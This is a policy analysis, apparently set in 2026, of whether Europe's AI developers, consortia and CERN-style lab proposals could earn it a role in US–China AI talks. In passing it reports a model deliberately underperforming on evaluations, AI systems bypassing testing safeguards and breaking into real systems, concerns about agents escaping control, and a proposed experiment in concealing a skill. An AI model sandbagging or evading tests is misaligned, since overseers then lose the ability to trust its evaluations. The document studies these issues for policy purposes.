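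A nearby developer can also give European authorities practice in testing models. During the preview, Mistral let some cybersecurity experts and state authorities use a version of Large 4 with fewer safety barriers. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* describes a separate private connection for them. This access resembles what American companies give AISI, and it did not require Washington's consent. However, Mistral improved the model after the authorities tested it, and their privileged access lasted about three weeks. Since 29 October, the American and Chinese governments have also been able to test the released model.

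The authorities could learn more by following a model through training than by testing a preview. The AI Office has no legal right to do this, so Mistral would have to agree. It might agree more readily than an American company, which would also have to consider its own government.

Governments can also bring a company's chief executive into talks. France chaired the G7 in 2026 and could give Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, a hearing that no European regulator would get. But when American executives warned in September that AI could threaten humanity's existence, Mensch called their comments self-serving. He has a point, since strict rules can protect established companies, but he also has a commercial interest in dismissing such warnings, because Mistral sells an alternative to models that American companies restrict. If European diplomats were trying to persuade Washington and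 Beijing that AI agents can escape human control, their best-known AI executive might undercut them.

### Something to give up

A country with its own developer could promise to restrict that developer. Suppose the United States and China agreed that no company should publish the parameters of a model scoring above a certain number on the Cyber Index. According to the figures Mistral published with the release, DeepSeek's newest Flash model scores 57, MiMo-V2.6-Pro 56 and Large 4 51. A limit of 55 would restrict the Chinese companies but not Mistral, so Europe's promise would be worth little. With a limit of 50, Mistral's cooperation would be essential, because otherwise anyone could get around the agreement by downloading Mistral's model.

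The second case would give Europe a reason to be in the talks, but as a party whose consent the others need rather than as a mediator. It would come too late for Large 4. Stock said that access is much harder to cut off once copies of a model are all over the internet. He meant this as a selling point for customers who remember the American government suspending Anthropic's models in June, but it is a drawback for arms control because Europe could bargain only with models Mistral had not yet released.

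The EU might also struggle to keep its promise, because the Commission has no clear power over a model that Mistral offers only outside the EU. France would probably have to pass its own law or persuade the company.

### Mistral's campaigns over the AI Act

Mistral has tried to loosen the rules it now has to follow. In November 2023, near the end of negotiations on the EU AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties for the makers of general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead. The proposal suited Mistral, which had Cédric O, a former French digital minister, as an adviser. The final Act kept the duties, with exemptions for some open-source models.

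In July 2025 the leaders of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, signed an open letter asking for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. The duties for general-purpose models still began on time in August, and Mistral signed the Code that summer.

Lobbying of this kind is ordinary, and a company can dislike a law and still obey it. But it makes Mistral an awkward source of expertise on risk for the AI Office, because the company wants the Office to ask for less. American officials who want to dismiss the EU's rules as a burden on innovation can also quote Europe's leading developer.

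### Would a host with a national champion look neutral?

Kydd's work on trust suggests that rivals should believe a tester only if it would rather see a deal fail than see either side cheated. A government with a domestic AI company also has a commercial interest. If a limit bound American and Chinese companies but not Mistral, customers would have a reason to switch to Mistral, so a European report that OpenAI had broken the limit would invite suspicion. Europe could reduce that suspicion by accepting the same limit for Mistral and letting foreign testers check its compliance.

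Beijing and Washington would also have different doubts. Beijing could see Mistral as a military supplier to a NATO country, because it signed an agreement with the French armed forces ministry in January 2026. Washington could see it as a competitor that also sells access to a Chinese model. Other European countries have less at stake. Finland and Ireland have no developer of Mistral's size, so they would find it easier than France to present themselves as disinterested, though both belong to a Union that promotes its own AI industry.

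Neither the United States nor China could demand complete neutrality without excluding almost everyone who understands the technology. American and Chinese officials already test each other's models while supporting their own companies. A lack of neutrality would harm Europe more in verifying an agreement than in drafting one, because the parties can read every word of a draft before they sign.

### The EUROPA consortium

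The Commission is also backing a model of its own through the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which it launched in February 2026 with EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme. According to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"*, a private company had to lead each bid, applicants needed experience with models of more than 100 billion parameters, and the single winner would get up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing for one year.

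The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) announced on 19 June that the winner was EUROPA, a consortium led by the Milan company Domyn. The consortium is to build an open-source model of more than 400 billion parameters that works in all 24 official EU languages. An article by Trabucchi in the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore called the award "a geopolitical decision".

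EUROPA is unlikely to overtake Mistral on these terms. A 2.5% share of EuroHPC's chips would equal Mistral's 3,800 only if EuroHPC had about 152,000 comparable chips, and its largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000. Meeting the Commission's minimum model size doesn't guarantee quality either. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, with 320 billion parameters, is below that minimum, yet it scored 42 on the index when Mistral's trillion-parameter preview scored 38.

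The consortium would add to the doubts about neutrality, because the Commission chose the company and its AI Office would supervise the resulting model. But in return for the publicly funded computing, the Commission could ask the consortium to let AI Office staff follow the whole training run and test the model at each stage, giving it a way to learn that it lacks with Mistral.

Such a model could be useful to Washington and Beijing without being near the frontier. Both would want to know whether a test for hidden abilities works before relying on it. EUROPA could train one copy of its model to conceal a harmless skill and invite American and Chinese testers to look for it. The exercise would work only if the consortium kept full training records and could show them to both sides afterwards, so that they could check for themselves what the model had learned.

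## Would a CERN-style AI laboratory make Europe more credible?

Mistral is a private company, and another company leads the EUROPA consortium, so Europe still has no public body with experience building frontier models. Many European scientists want to create one modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. *AI Preparedness*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, links the idea to influence abroad, arguing that "technical credibility requires genuine research capability" and that such research would give Europe more say over global standards.

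### What CERN is

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954 under UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency. Their physicists were leaving for the United States, and no European country alone could match the Americans or the Soviets. Chatham House describes CERN as both an international institution and a laboratory. It now has more than 20 member states, nearly all European.

CERN's members pay for machines that none of them could afford alone. Visiting scientists use the machines and take what they learn back to their universities. A treaty commits each member to at least seven years of funding, bars CERN from military work and requires it to make its results public.

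CERN also worked across the Cold War divide. In 1967 it made an agreement with the Soviet Union that let Western physicists run experiments at Serpukhov, near Moscow, where the Soviets were completing the world's most powerful accelerator. Such cooperation still depended on politics, and CERN ended its cooperation agreements with Russia in 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine.

A laboratory where American and Chinese scientists worked together on AI risk would be useful to a mediator, but none of the proposals for a "CERN for AI" has this as its main aim.

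### CAIRNE's treaty laboratory

CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories formerly known as CLAIRE, has campaigned for a shared centre since 2018. CLAIRE (2023) called for "publicly owned and operated AI infrastructure" and said nine EU governments supported its vision. According to the EU Science Diplomacy Alliance's *How to lobby for large international science projects*, CAIRNE's members wrote newspaper articles, organised events and argued that no single member state could pay for the centre.

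In *The European Commission is playing with words*, CAIRNE's chair and deputy chair, Hoos and Irgens, list the features of CERN that they want to keep. A coalition of EU states and like-minded countries would found the laboratory by treaty. Each country would send one scientist and one political delegate to the governing body, and neither industry nor the Commission would control it. Only governments would fund the laboratory, long term, and the work would be concentrated in one place. Its purpose would be to restore Europe's technological sovereignty. Hoos and Irgens do not name a budget.

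### The Centre for Future Generations' plan

*CERN for AI*, the first report from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), then called the International Center for Future Generations, proposed spending €30–35 billion over three years, about a third of what the EU spends on its main research programme over seven years.

In *Building CERN for AI*, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) turned this into a detailed design. The laboratory's mission would be "to pioneer the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI" and to speed up useful applications. About €25 billion of the money would go on data centres. At least a quarter of the computing and staff spending would go to foundational research, such as working out what happens inside a model and designing models with provable limits on their behaviour.

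The founding members would be countries in the EU and the European Economic Area, plus trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Each would have one political representative on the board, with votes weighted partly by contributions. The board would appoint the director and set its strategy, with advice from two panels of independent experts. Companies could help pay for the laboratory but not run it.

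The CFG team rejected a treaty as too slow. They preferred a joint undertaking, a type of EU body for public-private research, because EuroHPC took that form and was running ten months after the Commission proposed it. But EuroHPC had trouble hiring specialists and had only 36 staff in 2023. The CFG team blamed some of EuroHPC's administrative trouble on unclear governance and warned against copying its nationality rules for staff.

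### RAISE, the Commission's version

In February 2025 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said she had launched the idea of a CERN for AI. That November the Commission opened the pilot of RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025) had described RAISE as a virtual institute "envisioned as a 'CERN for AI'".

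RAISE is a set of research grants and shared resources, with no central laboratory. CEPIS's *EU Launches €107 Million RAISE Pilot to Boost AI-Driven Scientific Research* reports that the EU would also spend €600 million on access to AI gigafactories, very large computing centres that are still in preparation. Most of the Commission's examples of what RAISE might achieve are in sciences other than AI, including better cancer treatment and earthquake prediction, according to EUbusiness' *EU launches Resource for AI Science in Europe*. DevelopmentAid's *Apply AI* reports a €17 million call for "Science for AI", the part devoted to AI itself.

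RAISE is closer to the "CERN for AI in Science" that the Commission's scientific advisers proposed in March 2024 than to CAIRNE's proposal. CEPS's *Towards a European large-scale initiative on artificial intelligence* listed the two as separate ideas. Hoos and Irgens accuse the Commission of borrowing a popular name for something else, and judging by RAISE's budget and structure, they are right.

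The EU is also planning some research closer to frontier risk. A 2027 call published by CORDIS, the EU's research information service, covers attacks on frontier models, hidden backdoors and the risks of building such models into agents. Grants from calls like this could produce good science, but the teams would disband when the funding ended.

### A strategy based on access

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (September 2026) was written by experts convened by the economist Monika Schnitzer and edited by Daniel Privitera, who also helped lead work on the EU Code's safety chapter. The contributors, who also include the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager, stressed that it is not a consensus document.

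They argue that Europe needs guaranteed access to frontier AI, either by building its own models or by securing access to foreign ones. They focus on foreign models because a successful European frontier project would be extremely expensive. Tech.eu's *Europe at "acute risk of marginalisation" unless billions in AI funding committed* (2026) reports that they want €100 billion of public money to help raise Europe's share of the world's AI computing power from 5% to 15% by 2030, along with €1.5 trillion from private investors. Trend's *Experten mit Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb* quotes Schnitzer giving the investment as €1.3 trillion, so Tech.eu may have mistaken a dollar figure for euros.

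The strategy also calls for bringing frontier expertise into EU institutions and making Europe the world leader in testing and safety technology. Neither Tech.eu nor Trend mentions a shared public laboratory among the recommendations.

Data centres would give Europe leverage, which some scholars of mediation value more than knowledge. An American company that relied on European computing power would have a reason to keep European governments content. But Europe wouldn't understand a model just by hosting it, and data centre owners normally have no right to test what their customers run. Hiring frontier experts, as proposed, would do more for Europe's technical credibility and cost much less.

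### What the budgets would buy

| Project | Money | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| CFG's proposed laboratory | €30–35 billion over three years | Data centres, staff and research |
| AI factories and gigafactories | About €30 billion | Computing for researchers and companies |
| RAISE pilot | €107 million | Research that uses or studies AI |
| Microsoft | $80 billion in 2025 | Data centres and other infrastructure |

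CFG's laboratory would cost €10–12 billion a year. Microsoft's planned spending for 2025 was worth about €77 billion at the time, roughly seven times as much, and the largest American companies have since raised their budgets. Not all of Microsoft's spending goes into frontier models, because its data centres also serve ordinary cloud customers.

Von der Leyen said in November 2026 that the EU's computing centres included 19 open AI factories and seven gigafactories in preparation, according to Report.az's *Costa* (2026). Even if the whole €30 billion went to the gigafactories, each would get about €4.3 billion, around a sixth of what CFG wants to spend on data centres for one laboratory. The EU has therefore found a sum as large as CFG's but is spreading it over many sites.

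Bertin Martens (2024), an economist at the think tank Bruegel, judged that matching the computing centres of the big American companies was already too expensive for EU budgets and that the cost would keep rising. He added that Europe lacks the business outlets a frontier developer needs to recover its investment.

According to the *Frontier AI Initiative* from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), the cost of developing a frontier model grows 3.5-fold each year. At that pace, a model that costs €200 million today would cost about €8.6 billion in three years. CFG uses the figure to argue for starting soon, but it also means that a budget fixed at the start could fall far short by the end.

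### Building models or studying their safety

CFG wants its laboratory to study safety from the beginning and "one day" to push forward the world's most advanced systems. The second goal would cost far more, because a frontier developer needs enormous data centres and has to keep replacing its chips. A safety laboratory can do much of its work on models trained by others, including the Chinese open-weight models that are only months behind the frontier.

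At least a quarter of CFG's proposed budget would go to foundational research. That is at least €2.5 billion a year, more than 30 times the reported budget of Britain's AISI. A laboratory with a tenth of that research funding would still have over three times AISI's budget, and the EU could pay for it without waiting for private investors.

The safety laboratory would know less about how choices in training affect a model's behaviour. It could train small models to study this, although some problems may appear only in large ones. The laboratory might still be the better investment for talks between the United States and China. OpenAI could not reliably detect when Astra underperformed on purpose, and any agreement that relies on tests needs a solution to this problem.

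CFG's hardware programme could also help with verification. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest developing tamper-resistant chip features that would help to check how chips are used. A chip that kept a reliable record of its work might show that a company had respected a limit on training, without revealing the model. The American and Chinese governments would both have to be convinced that the chip had no hidden flaw, so the designers would need to let engineers from both countries inspect it.

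### Would Washington and Beijing trust its results?

Foreign governments could check some of the laboratory's findings without trusting it. If its researchers invented a test for concealed abilities and published it with a model that has one, American and Chinese scientists could repeat the experiment, then try the test on their own secret models without sharing the results. Physicists check one another's work in a similar way. In 2012, two teams at CERN using detectors of different designs both found the Higgs boson.

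If the laboratory declared a secret model safe, outsiders could not repeat the work, so they would judge the claim by who was in charge. CFG would deliberately put politicians on the board because it thinks open political control is better than a show of neutrality that allows hidden influence. That is a reasonable way to run a public body, but Beijing would see a board made up largely of American allies. CAIRNE's version would look more independent, because its delegates would include scientists and the Commission would not control it, but its promise of technological sovereignty would still make it a European project.

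CFG would offer partial membership to less trusted countries, which could join cloud-based and non-sensitive work but not vote. It suggests that the entry rules might cover democracy and human rights, with stricter standards for full members. Such rules would keep China out of full membership and perhaps partial membership too. Universities from non-member countries could still join particular programmes under strict security rules, so Chinese scientists might take part in some of the open research.

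Americans would find it easier to join as individuals, because a joint undertaking can hire from outside the EU. The US government is not among CFG's suggested founders, but it could still affect who else took part. The laboratory would almost certainly need large numbers of American chips, and the US could make their sale conditional on excluding Chinese researchers.

The laboratory would share less as its models improved, which would further limit cooperation. Petropoulos and colleagues propose letting anyone download its early models. If later models became too dangerous to release this way, the laboratory would license their parameters to selected firms, and it would run the most dangerous ones only on its own servers. Closed teams would do research with possible military uses, such as hacking. The laboratory would therefore share the least about the abilities that an American–Chinese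 agreement would be most likely to cover.

An open safety laboratory that built no frontier models would have fewer secrets to protect and could admit Chinese and American scientists on equal terms. It would still need to keep some material secret, such as test questions on weapons, but it could publish its methods. Such a laboratory would be closer to the original CERN than either a European rival to OpenAI or a network of grants.

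### Is physics the wrong comparison?

Critics can fairly say that CERN succeeded partly because no company was competing with it in research such as the search for the Higgs boson. AI companies compete for customers, pay researchers far more than a public laboratory can, and may release a better model before the laboratory's budget is agreed.

CFG accepts much of this and says its laboratory's research structure "cannot be a copy-paste". It modelled its research management on ARPA, the American defence research agency now called DARPA, which gives programme directors wide freedom and a fixed term to solve a problem. It wants the laboratory to choose problems that companies are unlikely to take up. It also cites DeepSeek as proof that a developer with comparatively little money can still make progress.

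CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro model was about eight months behind the leading American ones, so a developer with less money can stay close to the frontier without reaching it. Being that close would be enough for much safety research, but not for warning governments about dangers that appear first in the strongest models.

Physics has had rivalries too. CERN estimates that its next collider would cost about 15 billion Swiss francs, and notes that China is considering a similar machine that could end Europe's lead in the field. But this race is between governments and spans decades, so the loser would not go bankrupt, and a two-year delay would matter much less than in AI.

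The objection is therefore strongest against a laboratory that tries to build frontier models. A laboratory that studied their safety would face less commercial competition but would still have to compete with companies for staff.

Speed is a problem for both kinds. The French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a shared European laboratory in December 1949, and the CERN treaty came into force in September 1954, about four years and nine months later. If EU leaders proposed a treaty when they return to AI in February 2027, the same pace would bring it into force in late 2031. A joint undertaking would be much faster to set up, but as an EU body it would be harder to present to Beijing as independent.

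### What exists in December 2026

Europe has not built a CERN for AI, and no governments have signed a treaty for one or chosen a site. In June 2026 RAISE was still a virtual institute in its pilot phase, and the Commission was looking for members of its academic advisory board, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026).

The Commission has put more effort into computing and industry than into a CERN-style laboratory. In July it published the views of more than 100 experts on how Europe could strengthen its position in frontier AI. On 30 November von der Leyen received a plan for industrial AI with ten proposals and the same 15% target for computing power as the September strategy. IO+'s *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (2026), which summarises the plan, does not mention a shared laboratory.

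According to the European Commission's *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe*, any expansion of RAISE would come under the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, which the member states and the European Parliament have not yet agreed.

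## Has technical expertise won Europe a place in the talks so far?

In 2026 European leaders had the AI Act, the AI Office and, from September, ENISA's access to two frontier models, but no shared laboratory. Between June and December they tried several times to gain a part in decisions about frontier AI. If technical expertise helped them, it should show in what they offered or in how the US and Chinese governments replied.

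### Asking for models at the G7

The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, just after the American government had cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models. According to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, they discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let countries or companies outside the United States use advanced American models to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China.

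The Europeans were asking the Americans for access, and they offered customers in return. At a lunch with Trump and the heads of the AI companies, von der Leyen spoke of "complementary strengths". She said the United States had the frontier models, while the EU had innovative companies and was becoming a leading market for industrial AI (The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026)). In her reported remarks she did not offer help with testing. French President Emmanuel Macron also made a commercial argument, that nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*.

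Macron expected progress within weeks, and the American government relaxed its order on 30 June. But Lutnick attributed the decision to his department's work on Fable 5 and did not mention the Europeans. ENISA later got access to Mythos 5 through Anthropic's own programme. The summit may have helped, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

The leaders also asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. This gave European specialists a task, but it concerned the economy rather than the models' capabilities.

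China is not in the G7 and had little reason to welcome the scheme. Sources told The National that sharing technology among trusted partners would help stop China from catching up. A European government that gained access on those terms would know more about American models, but it would find it harder to persuade Beijing that it was impartial.

### Von der Leyen's invitation

On 16 September, in her annual speech to the European Parliament, von der Leyen backed the American companies' calls to slow the development of frontier AI. She said she would invite the main laboratories to discuss how the EU could support them. Reuters noted in *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026) that this put her at odds with Trump, who had dismissed the alarm.

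Von der Leyen's offer was more technical than the one in June. She announced joint work with Canada, Britain and others on evaluating and verifying models, early warning and AI security, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026). But most of this was still at the planning stage. The Commission had confirmed only six days earlier that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, and the EU's secure testing platform was unfinished.

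Von der Leyen said the AI Act was the basis for Europe's claim to lead because it gave Europe the standing to shape international work on AI risks. Members of the European Parliament were divided. Sceptics pointed out that most leading developers are outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Az EU csak álmodik az MI-fékezésről von der Leyen ígérete ellenére* (2026).

By early December there was no public sign that the laboratories had come. This is weak evidence that they ignored the invitation, because they may have talked to the Commission privately. They did answer the AI Office's formal requests for information, which carried the threat of a fine.

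### The Call for Control

Five days after the speech, during the UN General Assembly, the leaders of Finland and Norway published a joint appeal with other leaders (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Press reports put the number of countries at 20, 21 or 22. Twenty-two leaders signed, but one was von der Leyen and two were Finnish, which leaves 20 countries, eight of them in the EU.

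The signatories addressed three groups:

- They asked companies to adopt mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks.
- They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to trusted evaluation.
- They asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models cross capability thresholds.

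This covers much of what a mediator would need, but the signatories did not offer a tester, thresholds or a laboratory, or say who would make the testing mandatory. The companies that signed the EU's Code have already promised such testing, but the Commission cannot run its own tests on a model until the model is on the market.

The signatories also relied on other people's evidence. They wrote that AI systems had recently bypassed testing safeguards and broken into real systems. The public knew of such cases mainly through reports from Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic, METR and AISI. European leaders could cite these findings without having taken part in the tests, and Finland could help lead the appeal without a frontier developer of its own.

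On 22 September Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). He may not have meant this appeal in particular. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The missing French signature weakened the appeal's claim to speak for Europe. Three days after Trump's speech, Washington announced its own dialogue with Beijing.

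### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney made a more specific proposal in September for a "technology stability" body modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the body would evaluate models before release to check that they behave as intended. Solomon had discussed it with his G7 counterparts, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*.

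The initiative was Canadian, and the Europeans' role was to support it. Von der Leyen invited Carney to her September speech and named Canada as a partner in evaluation. Canada and Germany agreed to invest up to $300 million (almost certainly Canadian dollars) in LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit in Canada, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). Uuk reports that the think tanks that wrote to EU leaders in November asked them to back the board. Germany's money supports research that could help such a board, but most of the resulting expertise will be in Canada.

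A board that tested unreleased American models would need the consent of the companies and probably of the American government. Canada was in a poor position to get the government's consent because it had pulled out of trade talks with Washington in August. On 3 December Solomon called the board urgent but would not say whether it was certain to be set up, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). Neither Washington nor Beijing had publicly agreed to join.

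### Waiting for Washington to change its mind

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms, partly because of voters' worries about AI and data centres. The Commission then renewed its push for a global pact, hoping a weaker Trump and public anger at technology companies would make an agreement more likely. Uuk, summarising the Financial Times, writes that Brussels had so far failed to win Trump over. Von der Leyen saw an opportunity to discuss global rules with Congress but expected it to take time.

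The Commission was counting on American politics to improve its chances of a place in the talks, because European expertise had changed little since the summer. Its one new source of knowledge was the companies' answers to the AI Office. Virkkunen said that incidents such as the Hugging Face attack often cross borders and that Brussels was raising the issue in the G7, the G20 and the UN. An anonymised summary of the companies' answers would be useful in those meetings, but the Commission has not announced one.

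EU digital ministers made another round of appeals on 1 December, just after Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. Anthropic had also announced that unreleased Claude models had solved some of the mathematical problems underlying two encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. European governments therefore learned of a possible threat to their security from the company whose models had found it.

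Hungary's minister, Zoltán Tanács, wanted the EU to speak with one voice and promote an international agreement. Hungary had already made a technical proposal to place independent evaluators in frontier laboratories. His French colleague, Anne Le Hénanff, rejected the idea that AI safety was a matter only for other parts of the world, according to Newsbomb. Estonia's Liisa-Ly Pakosta called for a global understanding of dangers such as autonomous weapons (UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*).

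Others were less ambitious. Poland's Dariusz Standerski said that legislation was not the answer and asked for investment in cyber defence. Germany's Karsten Wildberger thought governments should take the calls for a slowdown seriously, but said the decision was not Europe's to make because Europe was still trying to catch up with the leading models. But a runaway model can also harm countries that did not build it, which is a reason to side with Le Hénanff.

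By early December neither Washington nor Beijing had publicly answered the ministers.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

No European body has a known role in the US–China talks. US and Chinese teams discussed AI in September during trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that he expected the two sides to use the new dialogue to warn each other directly about serious incidents and to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)).

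According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Xi also said the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". The signatories of the September appeal had used similar words, but the idea is too common for the similarity to show that they influenced Xi.

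The two governments reached these understandings without a mediator. A promise to keep humans in charge needs little technical drafting, and an incident channel can begin with a telephone number. In the exchange on testing, however, officials would have to explain how they obtain their results and where the methods fail. AISI could contribute a great deal to that discussion, and the AI Office could add its rules on incident reports, but neither has received a public invitation.

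### What Britain has gained from its testing record

Andy Burnham, who became British prime minister in July, has used AISI as a diplomatic credential. At the UN on 22 September he presented Britain as an "honest broker" and cited the institute's close work with the United States and the leading laboratories, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). He promised to make AI central to Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, which, unlike the G7, includes China. His model was the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups drafted principles for each country to apply.

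On the same day, Burnham announced a defence partnership in which British and American officials will speed up military uses of AI. Its purposes include deterrence, according to The Business Times' *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*. The partnership is a benefit of Britain's alliance with Washington, but it weakens the country's claim to be an honest broker, because one of the governments Burnham hopes to bring together is an American rival.

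Burnham made more direct use of AISI's knowledge on 30 November, when he told a parliamentary committee about a letter from the institute. It warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though this remained "highly uncertain". He also set out principles for a G20 agreement, including independent verification (HeadTopics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control*). EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) calls the proposal the Manchester Compact, after the city that will host the summit. The letter helped him make his case, but he had chosen AI as the theme two months earlier.

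Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says that Britain can lead through the G20 only with the United States and China on board. According to POLITICO, Burnham was unlikely to make a major move when he took over the G20 presidency from Trump in Miami in December, and planned to start with private talks. Few people knew what form an agreement would take. One person familiar with the discussions thought Britain might have to build something close to a coalition of the willing, which could leave out the United States, China or both.

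| | Britain | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Part in the US–China channel | None known | None known |
| Recent contact with laboratory heads | Burnham spoke to Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in late November | Von der Leyen met several at the June lunch, but there is no public sign that her September invitation led to a meeting |
| Place to pursue an agreement | Presidency of the G20 in 2027 | Participation in the G7 and G20 |
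| American answer to its proposal | No public commitment | Trump not persuaded |
| Chinese answer to its proposal | No public commitment | No public commitment |

Britain's record has brought it access to models, a better-informed prime minister and a good argument for hosting. But it did not receive the G20 presidency for its expertise, since the presidency rotates among members. Britain still wants more access. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, has called for more international testing and for access to the latest American models, according to Mediafax's *Șeful Băncii Angliei, avertisment cu privire la Inteligența Artificială*.

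### Did knowledge matter more than markets, alliances or neutrality?

Market power has worked better on companies than on governments. Developers answered the AI Office because they sell in Europe. Von der Leyen and Macron also mentioned customers when they asked Washington for models, but nobody has shown that this changed an American decision, and the EU's market did not lead Trump to support global rules.

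An alliance with Washington seems to explain more than technical expertise does. Britain got a defence partnership and, for most of the year, earlier access to American models than the EU. But neither the June order nor the release of Mythos 5.1 made an exception for Britain, and Washington has not brought any ally into its talks with Beijing.

The evidence on neutrality is thin because the governments that made the most prominent offers were mostly American allies. Geneva hosted the first US–China round in 2024, perhaps partly because Switzerland is neutral, but Switzerland is outside the EU and hosting a meeting requires no knowledge of AI. Singapore is less closely tied to Washington than Britain is. It signed the September appeal and has its own safety institute, but it has no known place in the talks either.

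Expertise has not decided who takes part in the bilateral talks. Britain has more of it than the EU and has better access to models, but neither has a place in the talks. Expertise also did not decide who proposed the new institutions. Canada proposed the board, and Finland and Norway led the appeal, which Britain did not sign even though its testers are the most experienced.

However, Washington and Beijing have not asked anyone to mediate, so Britain's absence does not prove that they doubt its competence. Expertise could become more valuable once the talks move from promises about human control to questions about tests. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July, and British knowledge could also shape the talks indirectly if American negotiators bring methods that the two institutes developed.
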